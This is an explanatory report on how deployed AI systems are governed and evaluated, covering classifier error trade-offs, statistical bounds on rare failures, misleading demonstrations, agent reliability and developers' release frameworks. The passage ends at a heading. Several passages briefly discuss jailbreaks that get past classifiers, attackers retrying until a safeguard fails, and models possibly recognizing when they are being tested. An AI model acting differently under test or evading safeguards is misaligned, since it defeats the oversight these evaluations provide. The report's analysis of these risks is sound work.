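# How deployed AI systems are governed, compared with the capabilities they demonstrate

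## Background: models, products, safeguards and release

Once an AI product is ready for release, governing it means deciding who may use it, which of its abilities stay switched off, who monitors its behavior, and who can correct or withdraw it. Developers train the underlying models. Cloud providers host them and resell access. Customers use the models directly or build them into their own services, and regulators set conditions on all of these parties. Developers publish a great deal about what their models can do, in launch videos, tables of test scores and customer stories. Much of this is accurate, but buyers and regulators have to determine what the product will do, and what it will prevent, when very many people use it every day.

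### Models and deployed systems

A model is a trained network. In today's language models, it consists of parameters (often called weights), which are the numbers that training adjusts, and an architecture, which specifies how a computer applies those numbers to an input. A model on its own has no screen, login or internet connection. A deployed system, which is what customers use, combines the model with instructions, tools, safeguards, access rules and monitoring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

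Laws increasingly depend on the distinction between AI models and AI systems. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found no clear, consistent definition of either term. They propose that, apart from the architecture, a component belongs to the model if it consists of trained parameters. The model therefore includes the weights and any adapter, a small set of extra parameters that a company trains and attaches to an existing model. It doesn't include the system prompt (the standing instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation) or a database in which the system looks things up. Filters are harder to sort. A list of banned words contains no trained parameters, but a classifier, a separate AI system that judges requests or answers and can block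 them, usually does. However its parameters are sorted, a classifier in practice works as a safeguard within the deployed system. AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, also count as systems. The European Commission reasons that an agent will usually have some form of interface, which is a system component.

Courts and regulators have already had to distinguish between a model and the product built on it. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with the developers rather than the underlying model, because components they had added caused the model to produce the material. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, then let it return after OpenAI added disclosures to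 the service. Those disclosures did not change the model, which may well have retained the personal data.

### A gap that runs both ways

A capability is something a model can do. A product feature is something a vendor has built, supports and lets the customer use. Some features need parts outside the model, such as a search tool for web search, and some capabilities never become features. A demonstrated capability is, more narrowly, what a model did in a particular demonstration, benchmark or evaluation, under the conditions of that test.

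A demonstration can overstate what a product reliably does. Suppose a travel company films its assistant rebooking a cancelled flight in two minutes. The film proves that the assistant can do this, but it doesn't show how many takes the company needed or what happens to a passenger with two surnames or a voucher from another airline. If the assistant fails on one booking in twenty, the film is still accurate, but staff have to rebook those passengers. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap" in which systems often do well in controlled tests before release and worse in real conditions.

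A product can also do less than its underlying model because someone has deliberately restricted it. A bank's chat assistant may run on a model that can write software, translate poetry and discuss tax law, while the bank's instructions confine it to balances, lost cards and opening hours. If the assistant refuses a customer's request for tax advice, that doesn't show that the model knows no tax law. Discussing tax law is a held-back capability, meaning one that the model has but this customer isn't allowed to use. Developers also hold back far more consequential capabilities. In June 2026, Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, launched one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, while Claude Mythos 5, with safeguards lifted in some areas, was for a small vetted group.

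### Where people control a deployment

Control over a deployed system sits at five points.

- At the release decision, the developer decides whether to offer the model and in what form, a cloud provider decides whether to carry it, and in some fields, medicine among them, a regulator must agree first.
- Through access rules, the developer and the cloud provider decide which customers may use the system, the customer decides which of its own staff may, and a government can bar certain users altogether.
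- Through blocking, the developer's classifiers and the customer's own instructions and filters stop particular requests or answers, some of which a regulator may have prohibited.
- Through monitoring, the developer, the cloud provider and the customer each watch the part of the traffic that they can see, and regulators collect reports of what went wrong.
- At withdrawal, the developer suspends or replaces the system, the cloud provider stops serving it or the customer switches it off, sometimes because a government has left them no choice.

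Even a leading AI model can become unavailable after release. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that both models returned on 1 July 2026, after a jailbreak (a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards) had led to US export controls.

Most of these controls depend on the model running on computers operated by the developer or a cloud provider. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that nobody can recall a model released this way, and that users can more easily remove its safeguards and can run it where no one is monitoring. Even when a model is hosted, the developer may see requests without knowing what business they serve, while the customer knows the business but cannot inspect the model.

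### False positives and false negatives

Any safeguard that sorts requests into harmful and harmless will make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless request that the safeguard flags or blocks, such as a chemistry teacher's question about reaction rates. A false negative is a harmful request that it lets through, such as a fraudster's request for a convincing fake bank letter. A jailbreak is a method for deliberately causing false negatives.

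For a given classifier, reducing one of the two errors increases the other. A classifier typically gives each request a score, and its operator chooses the score at which blocking starts. Lowering that threshold blocks more fraudsters, but also more chemistry teachers with legitimate questions. Only a better classifier reduces both errors at once. According to its documentation for a later version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic accepts some false positives, which it defines as uses that the classifier is not intended to block, in exchange for a wider safety margin.

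The balance between the harmful requests a classifier misses and the harmless ones it blocks depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are. If 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will block 950 harmful requests and miss 50. It will also block 9,990 harmless requests, so even with these low error rates, about nine in ten of the requests it blocks are harmless.

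An overall blocking rate is hard to interpret because it mixes justified blocks with mistaken ones. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, which would mean that false positives also occurred in fewer than 5%. The figure doesn't measure false negatives, because it counts only sessions in which the safeguards triggered.

### Why evidence of ability is not evidence of safety

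One success is enough to show that a model has an ability. A model that has found a serious flaw in a piece of software can find such flaws, even if its previous hundred attempts failed. But no single run can show that a model is safe, because that means harmful behavior is rare or absent across all the conditions in which people will use the product. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes this asymmetry precise for red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful output. A harmful answer that testers can reproduce is strong evidence that the model is capable of it, but a run with no harmful answer barely distinguishes a model that cannot produce one from a model that does so very rarely.

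Greater ability can also increase the potential for harm, since a system that writes working software can help to write malware. More capable systems are not automatically more reliable, either. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tracked AI agents over 24 months of model releases and found only small improvements in overall reliability. The gains were moderate on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and barely present on GAIA, a test for general assistants. Larger models were generally better calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely, but they were often less consistent. These measurements stop in early 2026 and models have improved a great deal since, so the size of the reliability shortfall may have changed. Buyers still need separate figures for an agent's ability to do a task and how reliably it does so.

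### How many trials it takes to bound a rare failure

It takes many runs without a failure to show that the failure is rare, and the number of runs determines how rare it can be shown to be. The standard tool for calculating this limit comes from medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addressed surgeons who were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. It recommends a formula, credited to the statistician Hanley, for an event that has not occurred in n cases. If n is greater than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the event's probability is about 3/n.

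If p is the true failure rate, the chance that one trial succeeds is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the failure rate at which there is a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure in n trials more than 95% of the time.

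With 300 trials and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. At that rate, a million uses would produce 10,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. Lowering the bound tenfold requires ten times as many trials without a failure.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
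|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The table applies only to a spotless record. A single failure in 300 trials moves the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

Kaur applied this reasoning to eight public test suites for AI models, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. If a model produces no harmful responses on that suite, its harm rate could still be as high as 0.14%, or about 1,400 cases in a million. On AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful requests, a model that misbehaves once in 1,000 requests would still pass every request 59% of the time. Kaur still sees value in such tests for harms that occur about once in 100 requests. For those harms, 299 prompts without a failure keep the chance of wrongly passing a model below 5%, and seven of the eight suites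 are long enough. For rare and catastrophic harms, the suites are too short by orders of magnitude. Proving improvement is also harder than setting a bound, because a tester needs roughly 3,700 prompts for each version to detect reliably that a new version has halved a 1% harm rate.

This calculation assumes that the trials are independent, and in AI testing they often aren't. Testers tend to write prompts from templates, and 25 variants of one request are likely to pass or fail together. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants of each request and ρ is the correlation among them. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 300 prompts provide roughly as much information as 88 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur treats this substitution as an approximation. Adaptive testing reduces the count further.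 If an expert sends a hundred probes and bases each one on the last answer, Kaur counts them as one trial.

The other assumption is that the test cases resemble real use. Strictly, they should be drawn at random from the same mix of situations that the product will meet. Kaur shows that without that link, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment, because the failures may all come from a kind of request that customers often send but testers never tried. Kaur compared AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary traffic. The suites may resemble real attacks more closely, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that could be used to check this.

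A company that knows how its system is used in practice can partly correct for a test whose mix of cases doesn't match that use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes how to group test cases into classes and weight each class's results by how often that class occurs in operation. For example, if a support assistant fails none of 270 English tests and three of 30 Spanish tests, its raw failure rate is 1%. If half the real customers write in English and half in Spanish, the weighted estimate is 5%, the average of 0% and 10%. That estimate is uncertain because it relies on only 30 Spanish tests, and weighting could not have produced it if there had been none.

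The assumption fails completely for attackers, who look for weak spots and try again instead of sending random requests. If a safeguard fails on 1% of independent attempts, someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. This is the same calculation that made 300 trials without a failure seem reassuring. A bound also no longer strictly applies once the developer changes the model or the customer rewrites the system prompt, because the tests were run on a different system.

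Testers can estimate the risk of some failures they have not yet observed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each test query will produce an unwanted behaviour, even if it has not yet done so. The largest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, which allowed the researchers to forecast failures at up to 1,000 times the query volume they had tested. A popular product can receive more queries than that, and its users will send requests that testers did not sample. Evidence about those requests can come only from monitoring the system after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST, found few established methods for such monitoring.

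## Why demonstrated performance differs from performance in use

A bound such as 3/n holds only if testers count every trial. A company making a demonstration can discard trials that went badly. It also picks the task, writes the prompts, decides how long the system may work and edits the video. These choices are often reasonable, since few people would watch an agent fill in forms for forty minutes. But they remove information a buyer needs to predict how the product will perform for the buyer's own staff.

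### Google's Gemini video of 2023

On 6 December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini model with a video that became the standard example of a misleading AI demonstration. Gemini appeared to talk with a person in real time while identifying hand-drawn pictures, interpreting gestures, creating games and spotting a sleight-of-hand trick. According to *Google Unlists Gemini Video After NAD Inquiry* (Mon, 2024), Google disclosed in a caption at the start that it had shortened the sequences, and in the description below the video, behind a "more" button, that it had reduced the latency, the delay before each answer.

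Viewers learned the remaining details from press reports. A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had filmed the footage first, then prompted Gemini with text and still frames from it. According to the trade magazine Assembly, researchers then edited together the successful responses. Gemini had interpreted the images, but it had not watched live video or held a spoken conversation.

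The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for US advertising, later opened an inquiry into the video as part of its routine monitoring. In September 2024, BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* reported that Google had voluntarily removed the video from its public listing. Government agencies can go further and penalize false claims. Several companies have since released assistants that do talk with users about live video, so the episode doesn't show what current models can do.

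### What a buyer cannot see

Companies tend to show tasks that their systems do well. Benchmark designers are also selective, though less so. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) observes that they have often favored tasks that are easy to specify or check. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) points to an earlier experiment that asked programmers to write a very basic web server and showed them the automatic tests it had to pass. Most programming work comes without such tests, and AI models' training data probably includes many similar servers. A buyer learns little from such a task about how a system will perform on work that has a vague goal or that only an experienced colleague can judge.

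Expert prompting hides how much skill a product requires, because someone who has tried a dozen wordings will show the one that works, and customers won't know which one to use. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Princeton researchers rewrote each task in five equivalent ways, much as one customer might ask to "cancel my subscription" and another to "end my plan". Many models remained sensitive to the wording, although most handled injected technical faults well.

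Computing time matters because a demonstrated result may have taken a long time, or a lot of money, to produce. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published both the model's score and the time it took. In simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer software, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. With both numbers, a buyer can judge whether 40 minutes is acceptable for the job, which isn't possible from a score alone or a video with the waiting cut out.

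The software around the model also affects the result. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning, with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, objects that OpenAI's launch chart compared this score with those of older models tested under less favorable conditions. The adapter may well be a fair way to test Astra if customers' products work the same way. But the comparison with older models is weak, because some of the apparent improvement may come from the adapter.

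Human help is probably the hardest of these factors to detect. An employee can tidy the input files, steer an agent away from a bad plan or finish the last step off camera, and the buyer will underestimate how many staff the product needs. Tesla's 2016 video of a car driving itself, for instance, left out the test runs in which drivers took over.

### One success and repeated success

Showing only the best of several runs can make a system look more reliable than it is. Suppose a system succeeds in 60% of its attempts at a task, and that the attempts are independent. A company that films five attempts has about a 99% chance of recording at least one success (1 − 0.4⁵), but only about an 8% chance of recording five (0.6⁵).

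| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 99% | 8% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 59% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 95% |

When a demonstration shows only the best of five attempts, viewers can hardly tell a system that fails two times in five from one that fails once in a hundred. Customers who use the system every day will quickly notice the difference.

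Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed pass^k. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines pass^k as an average across tasks. To estimate pass^k for one task from n runs with c successes, testers divide the number of ways to choose k of the c successes by the number of ways to choose k of the n runs. Three successes in five runs give an estimated pass^2 of 3/10.

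τ-bench made this measure widely known. According to systems-analysis.ru, the original release had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. An agent talks with a simulated customer and changes records in a database, and the benchmark software compares the final state of the records with the correct one. Future AGI, a vendor of testing tools, reproduces the original results for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. On airline tasks it succeeded 46.0% of the time on one attempt and 22.5% of the time on four in a row. For retail the figures were 69.2% and 46.2%.

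If every airline task had been equally hard, the agent would have succeeded four times in a row only 4.5% of the time (0.46⁴). The published figure is five times higher because the tasks differed in difficulty, and the agent solved some nearly every time and others almost never. For a given average success rate, equal difficulty produces the lowest possible pass^k and the highest possible pass@k, so the 8% and 99% above are the extremes for an average of 60%. If an agent instead always solved 60% of the tasks and never solved the rest, both measures would equal 60%, and a company could demonstrate the agent in a single take by choosing a task it always solves.

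The Princeton researchers ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each airline task. Outcomes varied even though they turned off the models' random sampling where they could. They score the consistency of each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, so a task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 and a task that succeeds in three runs out of five scores 0.04. On their dashboard, Princeton HAL's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, one agent has an accuracy of 83.1% and an average consistency of 0.77. Since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), these two averages also determine how often the agent would complete the same task twice in a row, which is about 76% after correcting for having only five runs per task. Another agent is almost as accurate, at 80.8%, but its consistency is 0.65, so it would succeed twice in a row only about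 70% of the time. A consistency score means little without the accuracy, because repeated failure also counts as consistent. An agent with an accuracy of only 32.1% has a consistency of 0.69.

Benchmarks can also make agents look worse than they are. Earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and accuracy rose significantly when the Princeton team kept only the other 26. In March 2026 the maintainers released τ³-bench, with corrected tasks and new banking tasks that require a lot of background knowledge. LLM Reference's *tau-bench*, a page that collects published scores, lists one model's developer-reported scores as 76.7% on airline tasks, 69.9% on retail and 38.1% on banking. For several of the highest scores, the page has no record of who ran the test or what software surrounded the model.

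### METR's trials with experienced developers

All τ-bench tasks are simulated. To measure how AI tools affect real work, Becker and colleagues at the evaluation nonprofit METR ran a randomized controlled trial between February and June 2025. They recruited 16 experienced programmers who contributed regularly to large open-source projects and had worked on them for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was, the programmers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

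The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI, though the size of the slowdown was quite uncertain (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). Economists had predicted a time saving of 39%, and machine-learning researchers 38%. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. They warned that the result might not hold for other kinds of work or for later models.

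The result of METR's first trial is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new recruits finished 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

METR considers even these figures unreliable, and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided work that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent reanalysis,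 estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially, which supports the suspicion that the missing tasks affected the results.

METR has since tried methods that don't require anyone to work without AI. In one, METR (2026) asked an AI model to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have taken to do the work in 5,305 coding sessions by seven METR staff. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times the actual time. Epoch AI, a research institute that used a similar method, treats such figures as an upper bound, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

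In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Self-reports warrant caution because developers in that trial believed they were faster when they were measurably slower. Still, nearly all of this later evidence points to a speed-up, though estimates of its size differ.

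### Agents in companies

Programmers can write code faster without their company shipping more software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms, from January 2021 to March 2026, to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. After a firm adopted coding agents, its engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests, which are packages of code sent to colleagues for review. But the number of tasks completed and put into use did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

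Code review absorbed much of the gain. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the code came back for revision. Chen and Stratton also found no sign that firms were taking on bigger tasks, which would have hidden a real increase in output. Their figures are firm-wide averages that include engineers who never used the tools, so the effect on active users is probably larger.

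Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar pattern among software developers. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that with AI tools, coding activity rose by up to 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. More apps reached the popular app stores, but downloads and user reviews didn't increase to match. A buyer who pays for finished software should expect a gain closer to 30%, even though a vendor could truthfully advertise 180%.

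The same problem affects claims about AI companies' own productivity. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that coding agents have at least doubled researchers' output, if each line is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. The extra revisions in Chen and Stratton's data give some reason to doubt the assumption, at least outside Anthropic.

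Three studies from 2026 come closer to comparing test scores directly with performance at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its own index of AI capabilities. These are among the strongest models on sale, so old technology doesn't explain the gap. However, Epoch is one employer with demanding standards, and a draft that falls short of them may still save someone hours.

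*WorkWorlds* (2026) tests one reason for such gaps. Benchmark builders usually create a separate environment for each task, with little in it beyond what the task needs. The WorkWorlds researchers built a whole company first, then ran the same tasks in it and in task-specific environments. All three agents scored higher in the task-specific environments, by different amounts. In the full company, much of the difference between two of the agents came from how well they found the relevant evidence. The study covers only one company and eight tasks because writing and checking the tasks took experts roughly 110 hours. In *Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research* (2026), which covers 62 tasks, scores fell for all three agents after expert review.

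In medicine, Epic's sepsis model performed worse in hospitals than the company had reported, and Microsoft has demonstrated its diagnostic system on simulated cases.

### When a demonstration understates a model

Demonstrations can also understate what a system can do, because customers find uses and methods that the developer had not planned for. Anthropic sorted sessions with its coding tool, Claude Code, by their main purpose. People were operating software in 17% of sessions, planning or exploring in 14%, and producing analysis or prose in 13%. A coding demonstration would not normally cover any of these. The newsletter Latent Space had early access to GPT-6 Astra and used more than 20 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) on practical tasks. Its writers were most surprised by how capable the model was as an AI engineer, which they had not expected to be a main theme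 of the launch demonstrations. They are expert users, though, so their experience is better evidence of what the model can do for skilled users than of what an average customer will get.

Rapid progress is a stronger reason to distrust old, unimpressive results. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active work to make a training program run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone had an AI model, so the pilot measures the newer model's gain over the older one. The gain over working without AI could be larger. The company data in Chen and Stratton's study end in March 2026, so they can't include the effect of more recent models. Review may also speed up, because the MIT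 Sloan researchers expect better AI to ease the human bottlenecks they found.

Models are also improving faster than before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal company data, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the assessment as finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. A field study that takes a year will therefore describe models that customers have already replaced.

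Most of the evidence for faster progress comes from tasks with clear answers, which limits this argument. Benchmarks tend to use such tasks, but the field studies suggest that ordinary work often lacks clear answers. Buyers can reasonably assume that this year's product is better than last year's, but it may have improved less on their own work than on the published tests.

Some customers won't get the improvement at all, because the developer has restricted the version they can buy. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, ran Fable 5.1 on a set of biology benchmarks and recorded 10,552 attempts. When the model answered, it reasoned better than Claude Opus 5 in several respects, but it refused a wide range of biological questions. On one benchmark it answered only 7 of 100 tasks.

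## How developers decide whether to release a model

Developers usually set restrictions like the one that kept Fable 5.1 from answering LatchBio's questions when they decide whether to release a model. The leading developers make that decision under a safety framework, a published policy that lists the safeguards required for particular capabilities. They write these frameworks themselves and can change them, although several laws now require them to publish one.

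### From the first tests to publication

To decide whether to release a model, developers first test its capabilities in the few fields where it could contribute to extreme harm, mainly biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The main danger is that they test without enough effort and a dangerous model looks harmless. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought it had probably not underestimated its models badly.

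Staff then compare the results with a capability threshold, a written description of an ability that would be dangerous without extra protection. The comparison is often inconclusive. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of its quick tests, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models arrive before such studies finish. In these cases Anthropic has applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

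Once the developer has chosen its safeguards, it tries to defeat them. Anthropic pays outsiders "bug bounties" for finding jailbreaks, and in February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method at least as good as all of them combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run against its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. Developers also let outside organizations test their models. These testers can publish or pass on what they find, but they can't veto a release.

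A few people inside the company make the final decision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) assigns it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Anthropic needs their approval only if its case for going ahead relies heavily on the marginal-risk argument that its models add little to the dangers other developers' models already create. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

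The last step is usually to publish a system card on launch day, which reports the model's capability and safety tests. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that it uses only internally. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gives eight claims to support its argument that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on their own. It then lists ways the claims could be wrong, including that models may recognize when they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes. METR later concluded that the report understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

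### Three frameworks compared

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share a basic design, but they cover different dangers and set different consequences for crossing a threshold.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields with thresholds | Known types of chemical and biological weapons; novel types; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; early work on misalignment |
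| Effect of crossing one | Anthropic follows its own plan of safeguards and explains publicly whether the benefits justify the risks | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", safeguards during development as well | Staff write a safety case, which an internal body must accept before general release |
| Role of competitors | Anthropic promises to delay only in defined competitive situations | OpenAI may relax a requirement if a rival releases a similarly risky model without comparable safeguards | Adoption may depend on whether other developers do the same |

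Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks, so a Claude model could break into well-protected networks without crossing any line in it, although Anthropic does restrict cyber abilities in its products. For known types of chemical and biological weapons, a model crosses the threshold if it significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic's plan at that level includes classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, continual attempts to find jailbreaks, and protection of the weights against theft. For novel weapons, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would have to recruit.

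These thresholds are hard to define, as the one for automated research illustrates. Anthropic counts it as crossed if, among other possibilities, AI progress runs at double its earlier rate, making two years' progress in one, and automation is a plausible cause. For example, if developers normally triple both their computing power and their efficiency in using it each year, the combined gain is ninefold. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), because each year's gain multiplies the last. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026, and acknowledges that it "has proven difficult to operationalize."

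All three companies now leave room to respond to what competitors do, though Anthropic previously did not. OpenAI's clause requires the company to confirm that the risk has changed, say publicly that it is lowering a requirement, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind presents its safeguards, including recommended levels of protection against theft of model weights, partly as proposals for the whole industry.

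### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model only if its abilities were far enough below the capability thresholds or if Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place, whatever competitors were doing. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take by itself from more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry but doesn't promise to follow alone.

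Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: ambiguous test results made a weak public case for collective action, governments had moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness, and a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. On the last point, it cited a report by the research organization RAND, which judged that protecting model weights against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the commitment by writing easier requirements for its highest safety levels, but it thought this would defeat the purpose. It also argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on leading models.

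Critics reply that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and cited the abandoned commitment, The Next Web reported. The disagreement is partly about what a pause by one company would achieve. Anthropic's argument is strong if rivals would take its customers and keep developing AI, but much weaker if Anthropic is well ahead of them.

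The policy deals with that second case. Anthropic promises to delay if it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It makes a similar promise if all the competitors at that level have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either situation applies. Because OpenAI sells models of similar strength, Anthropic would find it hard to show that no rival was close.

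Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the automated-research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, that model had not met the threshold. On 30 November Anthropic announced a delay, but news outlets disagreed about what it was delaying. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a delayed release. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

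Anthropic can therefore still pause, and since April its policy has stated explicitly that it may do so whenever it sees fit. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares even rose on the news. But the company's leaders can end such a delay as freely as they began it, which the old rule was meant to prevent. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay in which Anthropic's chief executive announced the delay, proposes legislation that would impose speed limits and outside evaluators on every leading developer.

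### How OpenAI released a model it rated "Critical"

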